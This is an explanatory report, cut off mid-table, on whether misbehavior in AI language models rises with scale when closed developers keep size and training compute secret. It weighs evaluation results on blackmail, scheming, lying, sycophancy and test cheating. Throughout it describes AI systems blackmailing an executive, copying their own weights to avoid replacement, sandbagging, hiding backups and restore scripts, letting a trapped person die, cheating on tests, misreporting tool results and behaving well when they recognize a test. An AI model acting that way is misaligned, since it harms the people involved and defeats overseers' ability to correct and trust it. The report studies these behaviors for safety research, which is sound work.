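# Inferring whether misbehavior grows with scale when the size and training compute of closed AI models are undisclosed

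## What a scale trend is, and what developers of closed models keep secret

Safety researchers test AI language models by placing them in staged situations and recording what they do. In one kind of test, a model working as an office assistant reads that an executive plans to shut it down, along with emails that reveal the executive's affair. The researchers run the scene many times and count how often the model attempts blackmail. Other tests count lies, sabotage or cheating on programming tasks. When researchers test models from several companies, some models misbehave much more often than others, which raises the question of whether larger models misbehave more. A *scale trend* is a systematic change in the rate of misbehavior as models grow.

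The results can be plotted as a chart with twelve dots, one for each model. Each dot's height shows the share of runs in which that model attempted blackmail, which is 2% for one model, 35% for another and 80% for a third. To look for a scale trend, the researcher also has to position each dot horizontally by the model's size. For most of the models, only the company that built the model knows its size, so the researcher can't place those dots.

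### What the chart measures

The size of a model usually means its *parameter count*, the number of adjustable weights inside it. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. (The rule counts only the parameters that work on each token, and some large models use just a fraction of theirs at a time.)

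Training has two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. *Post-training*, which includes safety training, then shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Two companies could start from the same pretrained model, reward different answers, and end up with one model that blackmails and one that doesn't.

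*Capability* is what a model is able to do, and *propensity* is how readily it does it. A model that can write a convincing blackmail letter for a crime novel has the capability, and its propensity is how readily it sends one to the executive in the test. The *misbehavior rate*, the share of test runs in which the model does the harmful thing, depends on both. A weak model may score 0% only because it never connects the affair in one email with the shutdown in another.

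Three statistical terms come up often in this report. A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together. If the misbehavior rate rose in a perfectly straight line with size across the twelve models, the correlation would be 1. A *confidence interval* is a range around a measured value that allows for chance. A model that blackmails in 20 of 100 runs has a measured rate of 20%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 13% to 29%. A *confounder* is a third factor that produces a correlation between two things when neither causes the other. If the company with the largest models also does the least safety training, the measured misbehavior rate will rise with size even if size has no effect.

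### Parameters, compute and capability

"Do bigger models misbehave more?" can be a question about parameter count, about training compute or about capability, and the answers can differ.

Models with the same number of parameters use different amounts of training compute if developers train them for different lengths of time. Doubling the training tokens for the 10-billion-parameter model above doubles its compute to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP without changing its parameter count. Capability doesn't strictly follow either measure, because better data and better training methods can improve it without adding parameters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A chart of misbehavior against those benchmark scores would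 put the two models side by side, while a chart against parameter count would put them at opposite ends. Researchers still often use capability scores in place of size because anyone can measure them.

For parameter count, a clean answer needs a *size ladder*: a set of models that one developer builds with nearly the same recipe at several known sizes. The researcher runs the same test on every rung, with enough runs to keep the confidence intervals narrow, and fits a line such as

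log-odds of misbehavior = a + b × log₁₀(parameters)

where the odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate, and the logarithm of the odds is the natural one. The slope b is the scale trend. If b is 0.7, a tenfold increase in size roughly doubles the odds, which would take a model from a 20% rate to about 33%. The intercept a absorbs everything that the models share, including their post-training. On a ladder there is one recipe and so one value of a. In a comparison across companies every company has its own, and the parameter counts are missing as well.

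Even in a well-designed series of models of different sizes, training compute rises in proportion to parameter count if every model trains on the same text, so either could explain a trend in misbehavior. To separate their effects, the developer would also have to vary the amount of training while holding size fixed.

### Developers' own size ladders

Some developers have charted misbehavior against scale for their own models. The best-known early case is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write large numbers of test questions and put them to Anthropic's internal models. One of the behaviors they measured was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the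 Anthropic team found that sycophancy rose with size up to 52 billion parameters, and that post-training on human preferences did not reduce it and sometimes increased it. Those models are small by today's standards, but the result still shows what researchers can learn when they know the sizes of the models they test.

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the exercise on Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions with no correct answer, on politics, philosophy and language research, and began each question with a user stating an opinion. They measured sycophancy as how often the model picked the answer that matched the user's view, over 1,000 examples per set. When they removed the user's opinion as a control, the models no longer preferred those answers. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another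 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion.

Post-training could easily have confounded the same experiment. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's sycophancy by 26.0%, more than making the model almost eight times larger did. An outsider who could see only the tuned 8-billion-parameter model and the untuned 62-billion-parameter one would have concluded that size *reduces* sycophancy. Wei and colleagues could avoid this mistake because they had both versions at every size.

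They had no firm explanation for the trend, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion. If so, part of the trend reflects capability, and larger models aren't necessarily more inclined to agree with users.

### What outsiders can repeat

Researchers outside the companies can still build this kind of chart with *open-weight models*. Anyone can download these models' weights, so their parameter counts are public. Newer studies of sycophancy in such models have found that it falls with size instead of rising. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models keep their position through more turns of pressure. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) used questions that have correct answers and found that larger models were less sycophantic.

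These results don't refute the earlier ones. Agreeing with a user about politics, where no answer is correct, is a different behavior from abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and knowledge helps a model resist only the second. The models and their training had also changed in the meantime. But the reversal is a good reason to doubt any claim that "misbehavior" in general rises or falls with scale, because a trend found for one behavior, on one test and in one set of models, may not hold for others.

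Open weights also let outsiders compare a model before and after post-training. In a scenario where users press for agreement with unethical views, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* reports that the pretrained version of Qwen-2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, resisted for an average of 1.77 turns out of 5, compared with 1.32 for the instruction-tuned version. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so all of the difference comes from post-training.

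None of this is possible with a *closed model*, which outsiders can query but not download. They get the finished model, usually without the pretrained version it was built from or other versions that differ only in size. It can also behave quite differently from the models in a research ladder. In preliminary experiments, Wei and colleagues saw no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard, which they guessed might be due to extra fine-tuning data or hidden instructions.

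### Who discloses size and compute

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic record of what companies reveal. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, judging each company by one flagship model chosen around May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before.

That fall may overstate the change, because only 9 of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged from 2024, the team made several of the others stricter, and some low-scoring developers entered the index for the first time. Some developers did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025.

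The index's four "model information" indicators are the most relevant to undisclosed scale. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four. One indicator covers basic properties, which include model size, architecture, components, and the kinds of input and output. A company can publish some of these and still get no point, so a zero is weaker evidence of a secret parameter count than it seems. Stanford HAI names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that no longer publish parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models.

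Anthropic earned one of the four points for model information. It must be the point for disclosing which other models a company's model derives from, because only seven companies scored any points in this category and seven earned that one. The published totals also imply that six companies earned the point for basic properties. They are the five that release their flagship's weights (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) and Writer, which sells AI to businesses and is the only one of the index's eight closed developers to earn that point.

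Developers disclose training compute even less often than model size. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer disclose how much went into the final training run. Open-weight models can lack this figure too, since the weights reveal a model's parameter count but not how long the developer trained it. It can often be estimated, though. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclose the size of their training data, and the rule of thumb then gives a rough figure. For closed models with neither number, outside groups make estimates. When a developer reports no details, Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of notable models, falls back on benchmark performance, so some "compute" figures are capability scores converted into units of compute.

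Wan and colleagues note that developers reveal the least about the models thought to have used the most compute. They suggest that companies treat their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. This is about the worst pattern of missing data for finding a scale trend, because the known points are mostly at the small end and the models people most want to know about lie beyond them.

### What European regulators can ask for

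The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires the technical documentation of a general-purpose AI model to include the number of parameters and the computational resources used in training. Developers must give this documentation to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, when it asks.

How precise the numbers must be depends on who receives them. The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, a template for companies that follow the EU's voluntary code on complying with the Act, sorts each item by recipient:

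| Recipient | Parameter count | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office, on request | two significant figures | two significant figures |
| National authorities, through the AI Office | size band | order of magnitude |
| Companies that build products on the model | size band | not included |
| The public | not included | not included |

The bands are coarse for the largest models, where precision matters. The highest is "more than 1 trillion" parameters, so models with 1.2 trillion and 5 trillion would fall in the same band.

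The public has no right to any of these figures. The Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter* only encourages companies to consider publishing some of their documentation, and the EU AI Act's *Article 53* requires regulators to keep whatever they obtain confidential. Developers do have to publish a summary of the content they trained on, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. But the official template for that summary asks for the amount of text in three bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which is too wide a range for anyone to work out a model's training compute.

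Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. If its supervisory work required models' sizes and training compute, the office could request them and plot misbehavior against scale, using values given to two significant figures. Its confidentiality duty would then prevent it from showing the chart to the researchers who measured the misbehavior.

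## The view that misbehavior rises with capability

Some researchers take the differences between models largely at face value and conclude that more capable models misbehave more. If they are right, the undisclosed parameter counts matter less than they seem to, because capability drives the misbehavior and outsiders can measure capability themselves.

### Noticing, planning and acting

The argument starts from what misbehavior requires. To blackmail the executive in the office test, a model has to notice that the affair gives it leverage over the person who plans to shut it down. It then has to plan what to threaten and whom to write to, and finally it has to send the email without botching it. A weak model can fail at any of these steps. Roughly,

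misbehavior rate = propensity × P(notice) × P(plan) × P(execute)

where propensity is the chance that the model goes through with it when it is fully able to, and each P is the chance of getting through that step, having got through the earlier ones.

Suppose two models each have a 50% propensity to blackmail, but the weaker one completes each step 30% of the time and the stronger one 90% of the time. The weaker model will blackmail in about 1% of runs and the stronger one in about 36%, even though their propensity is the same.

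Under the same formula, the rate levels off at the propensity (50% here) once a model completes every step almost every time. So the argument predicts a steep rise from near zero among weak models, but is little help in predicting the difference between two strong ones. For rates to keep rising among strong models, either the test has to be hard enough that they still fail some steps, or propensity itself has to rise with capability.

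### Apollo Research's comparison of model generations

The best-known evidence for this view is Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025). Apollo Research tests AI models for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the model's developers or users don't want. It published a suite of these tests in December 2024, and in June 2025 it ran them on models released since then.

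The suite has seven tasks. In the self-exfiltration task, the model learns that a successor is about to replace it and can copy what look like its own weights to the successor's server. In Sandbagging QA, the model can answer questions badly on purpose to avoid a procedure that would remove some of its abilities.

Apollo Research ran the tasks in two main settings. In the *Strong Goal Nudge* setting, the prompt gives the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and emphasizes that "nothing else matters." In the *No Nudge* setting, the prompt gives the goal without this emphasis. Sandbagging QA also has a *No Goal* version, which omits both.

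Apollo Research compared each company's newer models with an older baseline model from the same company, which was Claude Sonnet 3.6 for Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro for Google DeepMind and o1 for OpenAI. It marked every task on which a newer model schemed significantly more or less than its baseline.

More capable models schemed more on average in both settings. But the results varied widely between tasks, and in several cases a newer model schemed significantly more than its baseline on some tasks and significantly less on others. Those reversals don't fit the notice-plan-execute argument. A more capable model should be at least as good at every step of every task, so where it schemed less, something besides capability must have changed, most likely its propensity to scheme.

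Some of the marked differences could also be noise. Apollo Research doesn't name the significance test behind them. In a separate comparison of two versions of Claude Opus 4, it counted a difference as significant if one version's rate fell outside the 95% interval around the other's. This rule doesn't account for the chance error in the first version's rate. With equal numbers of runs, it would mark about one in six comparisons between identical models as significant, instead of one in twenty. If Apollo Research used the same rule to compare generations, a few of the increases and reversals are probably spurious. The average over tasks is less affected by this problem.

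The transcripts fit the mechanism well. In one, an early version of Opus 4 forged a legally binding commitment to its preferred strategy, drafted a press release announcing it, hid backup copies of itself and wrote scripts to restore its settings after its removal. Apollo Research had not seen earlier models do anything so elaborate. The plan would probably have failed even in the toy environment, partly because the model had misconfigured the scheduled job meant to run the scripts. This model could notice and plan but fell short on execution, so the rate of *successful* scheming could still rise with further capability.

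### Why the same-company baseline helps

Differences in safety training can confound a scatter plot that pools many companies' models. Comparing a model with its predecessor from the same company avoids much of this problem, because subtracting the older model's log-odds from the newer one's cancels the company's intercept *a* in the scale-trend equation and leaves only the effect of the difference in capability. Apollo Research could make this comparison separately for three companies, so no single company's practices can account for the whole result.

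The cancellation works only if *a* stays the same between generations, and companies often revise their post-training. For example, Opus 4's rate in the weakly prompted settings roughly halved between an early version and the released one. A newer model differs from its predecessor in capability, post-training and age, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Apollo Research also had no measure of scale. It treated the newer models as more capable, which is reasonable for these models but doesn't show how much misbehavior a given increase in capability would add.

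### Preferences against exam scores

Two other studies from 2025 did plot their results against a measure of scale. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) examined what models prefer rather than what they do, which bears on whether propensity itself changes with capability.

They tested 23 models, 18 with open weights and 5 closed. (An appendix lists 33 for most of the experiments.) Their stand-in for scale was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. They showed each model pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which it preferred. From many such choices among 500 outcomes, they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. The method treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so the probability that a model prefers x to y is

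P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's preferences are coherent.

Models with higher MMLU scores had more coherent preferences. In the most capable models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Another test used uncertain events, such as an election whose winner isn't known. A consistent chooser values such an event at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the value a model gave an event and this average shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.676.

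That correlation is about consistency, not misbehavior. The more worrying result concerns *corrigibility*, a model's willingness to let people change its values. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and checked whether the model disliked larger flips more. This tendency strengthened as scores rose, so more capable models were less willing to have their values changed. Even if propensities change with capability, though, they don't all get worse. More capable models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, and their preference for other kinds of power showed no trend.

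The corrigibility result also has a simpler explanation. If a weak model's preferences are nearly random, its aversion to a flip in those preferences can't track the size of the flip, so it scores as fairly corrigible by default. The trend may partly show stable preferences appearing for the first time. Mazeika and colleagues add that their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

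### Lying against training compute

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models lie, using 1,500 scenarios that pressure a model to make a false statement. They also asked each model about the same fact neutrally, several times, to find out what it "believed." A statement made under pressure counts as a lie only if it contradicts this belief, so being wrong about the fact isn't enough.

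Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, honesty, defined as one minus the lie rate, had a Spearman correlation of −0.599 with training compute. This correlation uses only the models' rank order on each measure. Models trained with more compute tended to lie more, even though they had more factual knowledge, as measured by accuracy, which had a correlation of +0.873 with compute.

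Ren and colleagues give no source for their compute figures. The figures for the GPT and Claude models must be estimates, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training compute. Rough estimates are good enough for a rank correlation as long as they put the models in about the right order. A bigger limitation is that most of the 27 models are Llama and Qwen models, many of them small, so the correlation mainly describes the change from small to mid-sized models.

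Their full results also contain something better than the headline correlation, a size ladder. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, as percentages of scenarios:

| Parameters | Lied | Explicitly honest | Neither | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 15.4 | 15.9 | 68.7 | 49 |
| 1.5 billion | 26.9 | 25.7 | 47.4 | 51 |
| 3 billion | 33.8 | 30.7 | 35.5 | 52 |
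| 7 billion | 39.0 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 57 |
| 14 billion | 47.7 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 64 |
| 32 billion | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 60 |
| 72 billion | 49.2 | 23.2 | 27.6 | 68 |

The lie rate more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, but the smallest model is hardly more honest than the others. In more than two-thirds of scenarios, it evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief to contradict. Among scenarios where a model either lied or was explicitly honest, the share of lies rises from 49% to 68%. This correction is rough because the excluded scenarios include deliberate evasion as well as ignorance. It suggests that a good part of the raw trend comes from small models lacking consistent beliefs to contradict, but that some increase remains.

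Ren and colleagues made a similar correction across their models by dropping the cases where a model had no belief. The correlation with compute weakened but stayed negative. On a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared.

In other model families in the same results, the lying rate falls at the largest size. Llama 3.1 lied in 23.5% of scenarios at 8 billion parameters, 43.5% at 70 billion and 28.0% at 405 billion. Qwen1.5's rate fell from 47.8% at 72 billion to 35.6% at 110 billion. The notice-plan-execute formula can explain why a curve flattens, but not why it falls this far. Ren and colleagues concluded that the more honest models' scores probably result from design decisions and fine-tuning as well as capabilities from pretraining.

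### Capability mixed with propensity

The main objection to this evidence is that a higher rate need not mean a stronger inclination. Apollo Research raises this objection to its own tests. It designed the Strong Goal Nudge, a prompt that tells a model to pursue its goal above everything else, to measure capability alone. With this prompt, the rate should depend only on whether the model can work out that scheming would help, and not on its own inclinations. In practice, a model can work this out and still decline to scheme, so a model that schemes in 70% of runs may be no more capable of scheming than one that does so in 30%.

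The No Nudge setting has the same problem, since the prompt still supplies a goal. Apollo Research considers only the No Goal version of Sandbagging QA a clean measure of propensity, because any goal the model pursues there must come from its training. *SchemeArena* (2026), a newer test suite, separately measures how often agents scheme unprompted and how often they succeed when they get guidance on how to scheme.

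Defenders of the view can reply that risk depends on both capability and propensity. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a highly capable AI is less worrying if it has no wish to harm people. Likewise, a model inclined to blackmail someone poses little threat if it can't write a coherent email. A company about to give a model access to its email wants to know how often the model will actually misbehave, and the misbehavior rate measures this, whatever mix of ability and inclination produced it. Apollo Research has moved toward a similar approach to scheming, no longer trying to separate the two clearly and instead looking for whatever evidence is most useful.

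I think this reply is right about risk in general, but it justifies relying on less of the evidence than it might seem to. The rate in a test matters to that company only if the test resembles the company's own use of the model. Telling a model that nothing but its goal matters raises its propensity to misbehave well above what an ordinary user would see, and Apollo Research is unsure how its results carry over to real deployments. The mix of capability and propensity behind a rise also matters for forecasting, because a rise from capability alone stops once models can do every step, while a rise in propensity could continue.

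### Newer models

If capability still drives misbehavior, the models of late 2025 and 2026 should misbehave more than those Apollo Research tested. One recent test fits this prediction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated cybersecurity evaluations and recorded how often a model attacked targets outside the exercise. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Like Apollo Research's comparison, this one covers only one company's models. AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts rather than what a user would see.

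Studies of cheating on programming tasks give mixed evidence, partly because capability has two opposite effects. A more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat, but it needs to cheat less often because it can solve more of the tasks honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed the second effect by altering the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Among eight models, the more capable ones generally cheated more on the harder set of tasks, and GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 54% or 76% of them, depending on the type of alteration. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7.

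When a task has an honest solution, more capable models tend to cheat less. *SpecBench* (2026) measured cheating as the gap between a model's results on visible and hidden tests, and found that the gap was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that cheating fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, although OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on ambiguous problems. It also raises the possibility that cheating only appears to decline on a fixed set of tasks because it has moved to harder tasks outside the set.

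Even so, the newest results on ordinary tasks are hard to reconcile with this view, because some of the most capable models available cheat least. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

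Blackmail is a better test because being good at the assigned work doesn't remove the incentive to blackmail. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 decisions each in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. They compared the results with a capability score that combined MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the correlation between capability and safe behavior was −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 models they added in July 2026, and −0.16 across all 40.

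The samples are too small to show that the trend has faded. The 95% interval for the original −0.44 runs from −0.85 to +0.09, so even the first trend could be due to chance. The interval for the change also includes zero. But the added models don't support the view. Neither does *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), which had 12 frontier models run competing businesses in a simulated market and found no correlation between a model's capability rank and how often its emails were misaligned.

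The evidence that misbehavior rises with capability is strongest among weaker models, where the notice-plan-execute argument predicts it, and much weaker among the most capable ones. But the most capable models may have low rates because they are better at recognizing tests and behave well when they do, and the measured rates alone can't rule that out. In July 2026, Apollo Research observed that visible misbehavior was dropping in frontier models, and asked whether they were becoming aligned or just getting better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. It found that production reinforcement learning makes models seek reward more.

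## The view that developers' training choices explain the differences

Other researchers attribute the differences between models mainly to developers' training choices. Each developer decides which answers to reward in post-training, which tasks to train its agents on and how much safety training to add. On this view, these decisions determine a model's propensity to misbehave, which varies so much between models that the variation outweighs any effect of size.

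If developers' training choices explain the differences, models of the same size from different developers should misbehave at very different rates. A model's rate should also change when its developer trains it further without making it larger. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Seven models of known size

In 2026, researchers ran the office blackmail test 100 times on each of seven open-weight models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each response as blackmail or not. The researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for words suggesting they had considered using the affair as leverage.

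| Model | Developer | Parameters | Considered leverage | Blackmailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 12 billion | 95% | 28% |
| Ministral 8B | Mistral | 8 billion | 99% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 72 billion | 53% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 70 billion | 29% | 3% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 14 billion | 23% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 8 billion | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | 7 billion | 8% | 0% |

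Gemma 3 12B blackmailed about nine times as often as Llama 3.1 70B, a model almost six times its size. Ministral 8B and Llama 3 8B are the same size, yet Ministral blackmailed in 18 runs and Llama in none. Across the seven models, the Spearman correlation between size and blackmail rate is about 0.26, below the roughly 0.79 needed for statistical significance.

The "considered leverage" column strengthens the case because it roughly measures the "notice" step of the notice-plan-execute formula. Phi-4 considered leverage in 23 runs and never acted on it. If it had followed through as often as Gemma did, it would have blackmailed in about 7 runs, and Qwen 2.5 72B would have done so in about 16 runs instead of 4. A 72-billion-parameter model can write a threatening email, so the shortfall probably reflects propensity. Even when the researchers told Phi-4 that all strategies were acceptable,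 it blackmailed in only 1% of runs, while the same instruction pushed Gemma and Ministral above 60%.

### Larger models from the same developer

Someone who thinks scale matters can respond by using the same table to compare only models from the same developer. It allows two such comparisons, and in both the larger model blackmailed slightly more often, at 4% versus 0% for the Qwen models and 3% versus 0% for the Llama models.

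Neither increase is significant by itself, but together the larger models blackmailed in 7 of 200 runs and the smaller ones in none, a gap that chance would produce only about 1.5% of the time. The larger models also considered leverage more often. The rate rose from 8% to 53% for Qwen and from 14% to 29% for Llama, and both increases are significant.

The larger models could have blackmailed more often only because they noticed the opportunity more often. Llama 3.1 70B blackmailed in about one in ten of the runs where it noticed the opportunity. Llama 3 8B noticed it in only 14 runs, so even with the same propensity it would have about a one-in-four chance of never blackmailing. For the smaller Qwen model, that chance would be better than even. The absence of blackmail from these two models is therefore weak evidence of good safety training. In a later test by the same researchers, Qwen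 2.5 7B leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs.

This evidence has two problems. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are different releases, so Meta may have changed more than the size. The keyword search is also crude and seems to have missed two of the three runs in which Llama 3.1 70B used blackmail.

I still don't think the same-developer comparisons show that size is the main explanation. Making a model roughly ten times larger added 3 or 4 percentage points to the rate, while switching developers at roughly the same size changed it by as much as 28. Size alone doesn't explain how often models consider leverage either, since the two that did so most often have only 8 and 12 billion parameters.

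The better argument for scale comes from Anthropic, which created the scenario and in 2025 reported blackmail rates of around 80% to 96% for several leading models, far above the rate for any of the seven in the table. Those models were probably much larger, but most also came from other developers.

### Newer models from four developers

The researchers then extended the study to 22 models from nine developers, again with 100 runs per model in each condition. These are the blackmail rates without any added instructions for four of the developers:

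| Developer | Older model | Newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 91% | GPT-5.4: 1%; GPT-5.5: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 96% (Anthropic's own figure) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7: 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat: 72% | V3.2: 94%; V4 Flash: 95%; V4 Pro: 99% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 99% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 95% |

This is some of the strongest evidence for the training view. All four companies' models became more capable, but the blackmail rate fell sharply at two of them, rose at DeepSeek and stayed high at Google. Capability can't explain all of these results if it has the same effect at every company.

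Perhaps misbehavior rises with capability up to a point and then falls, and DeepSeek hasn't reached that point. US government evaluators judged its V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models. Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to explain this way, because it came out at about the same time as GPT-5.4 and blackmailed in 95% of runs.

The individual trends are less well supported than the overall contrast. DeepSeek's rise is a single jump, from 72% to 94%, since the differences among its three newer models could be due to chance. The Anthropic comparison combines results from two studies, because the researchers didn't test Opus 4. They measured a rate of 91% for GPT-4.1, compared with 80% in Anthropic's study, so the two setups don't give identical results, but that 11-point difference can't explain the 96-point fall in the Anthropic comparison.

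The researchers ran two more scenarios on some of the models. In one, the model could leak confidential documents. In the other, the executive was trapped in a server room with failing environmental systems, and the model could cancel the emergency response and let him die. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did these things in at most 1% of runs. Results for other models were very uneven:

| Model | Blackmailed | Leaked documents | Let the executive die |
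| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 54% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 98% | 16% |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, blackmailed in 71% of runs but let the executive die in only 4%. A lack of capability seems unlikely to explain that difference, since canceling an emergency response takes less skill than blackmail. Training that discouraged some harms more than others is a more plausible explanation, although the scenarios also differ in their emails and tools.

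The near-zero rates don't show what kind of training produced them. The Claude models considered leverage in every run and still refused, so they noticed the opportunity. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test. The scenario had been public since 2025, and newer models may have seen it, or others like it, during training. A developer could therefore have reduced the measured rate more than it reduced blackmail in real use. Training would still explain the low rates, but they would be much less reassuring.

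### Two versions of Claude Opus 4

Comparisons between generations don't show how much the models' size changed. Apollo Research got closer to isolating the effect of training by comparing two *checkpoints* of Claude Opus 4, copies of the model saved at different points in its development.

Two checkpoints of one model normally have the same parameter count, because further training changes the values of the weights, not their number. Training compute increases only by the amount used between the two checkpoints. If that adds 10% to the total, and the slope *b* in the scale-trend equation is 0.7 per tenfold increase in compute, the log-odds of misbehavior would rise by only 0.7 × log₁₀(1.1), or about 0.03. Halving a misbehavior rate from 20% to 10% requires the log-odds to fall by about 0.81, which scale alone would produce only if the developer cut compute by a factor of about 14.

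Apollo Research pooled the results from all seven of its scheming tasks. When the prompt gave the model a goal without emphasis, or no goal at all, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. The scheming rate fell on five tasks and rose on one. In the Strong Goal Nudge setting, it fell on four tasks and rose on three, and the overall rate didn't change significantly.

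One would expect this if the later training reduced the model's inclination to scheme but not its ability. Or the training may have changed the model's default behavior in a way that a forceful prompt could override. Apollo Research didn't know how Anthropic had trained either version, so the comparison shows that something in the later training mattered but doesn't identify what.

A supporter of the capability view can point out that the released Opus 4 still schemed more than every Sonnet model, Anthropic's less capable line. Training halved the rate of scheming in one setting but didn't remove the difference between the two lines.

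### Deception in nine newer models

If a developer's training choices matter most, models from the same developer should also behave alike even when their capabilities differ. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine recent models in *DECEPEVAL*, using 1,532 tasks that they wrote in two versions. The neutral version gave ordinary instructions, and the other added a reason or opportunity to deceive, such as a reward for success or a lack of checking. An agent counted as deceptive if it misrepresented facts it had been given, for example by claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file didn't exist. This definition helps separate deception from simple mistakes.

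The tasks covered tool use, coding and long workflows. Three developers had a pair of recent models at different product tiers, and these are their deception rates with the added inducement:

| Lower-tier and higher-tier model | Tool use | Coding | Long workflows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | 36% and 36% | 68% and 64% | 79% and 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol | 46% and 37% | 27% and 32% | 85% and 48% |
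| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | 78% and 81% | 44% and 22% | 99% and 99% |

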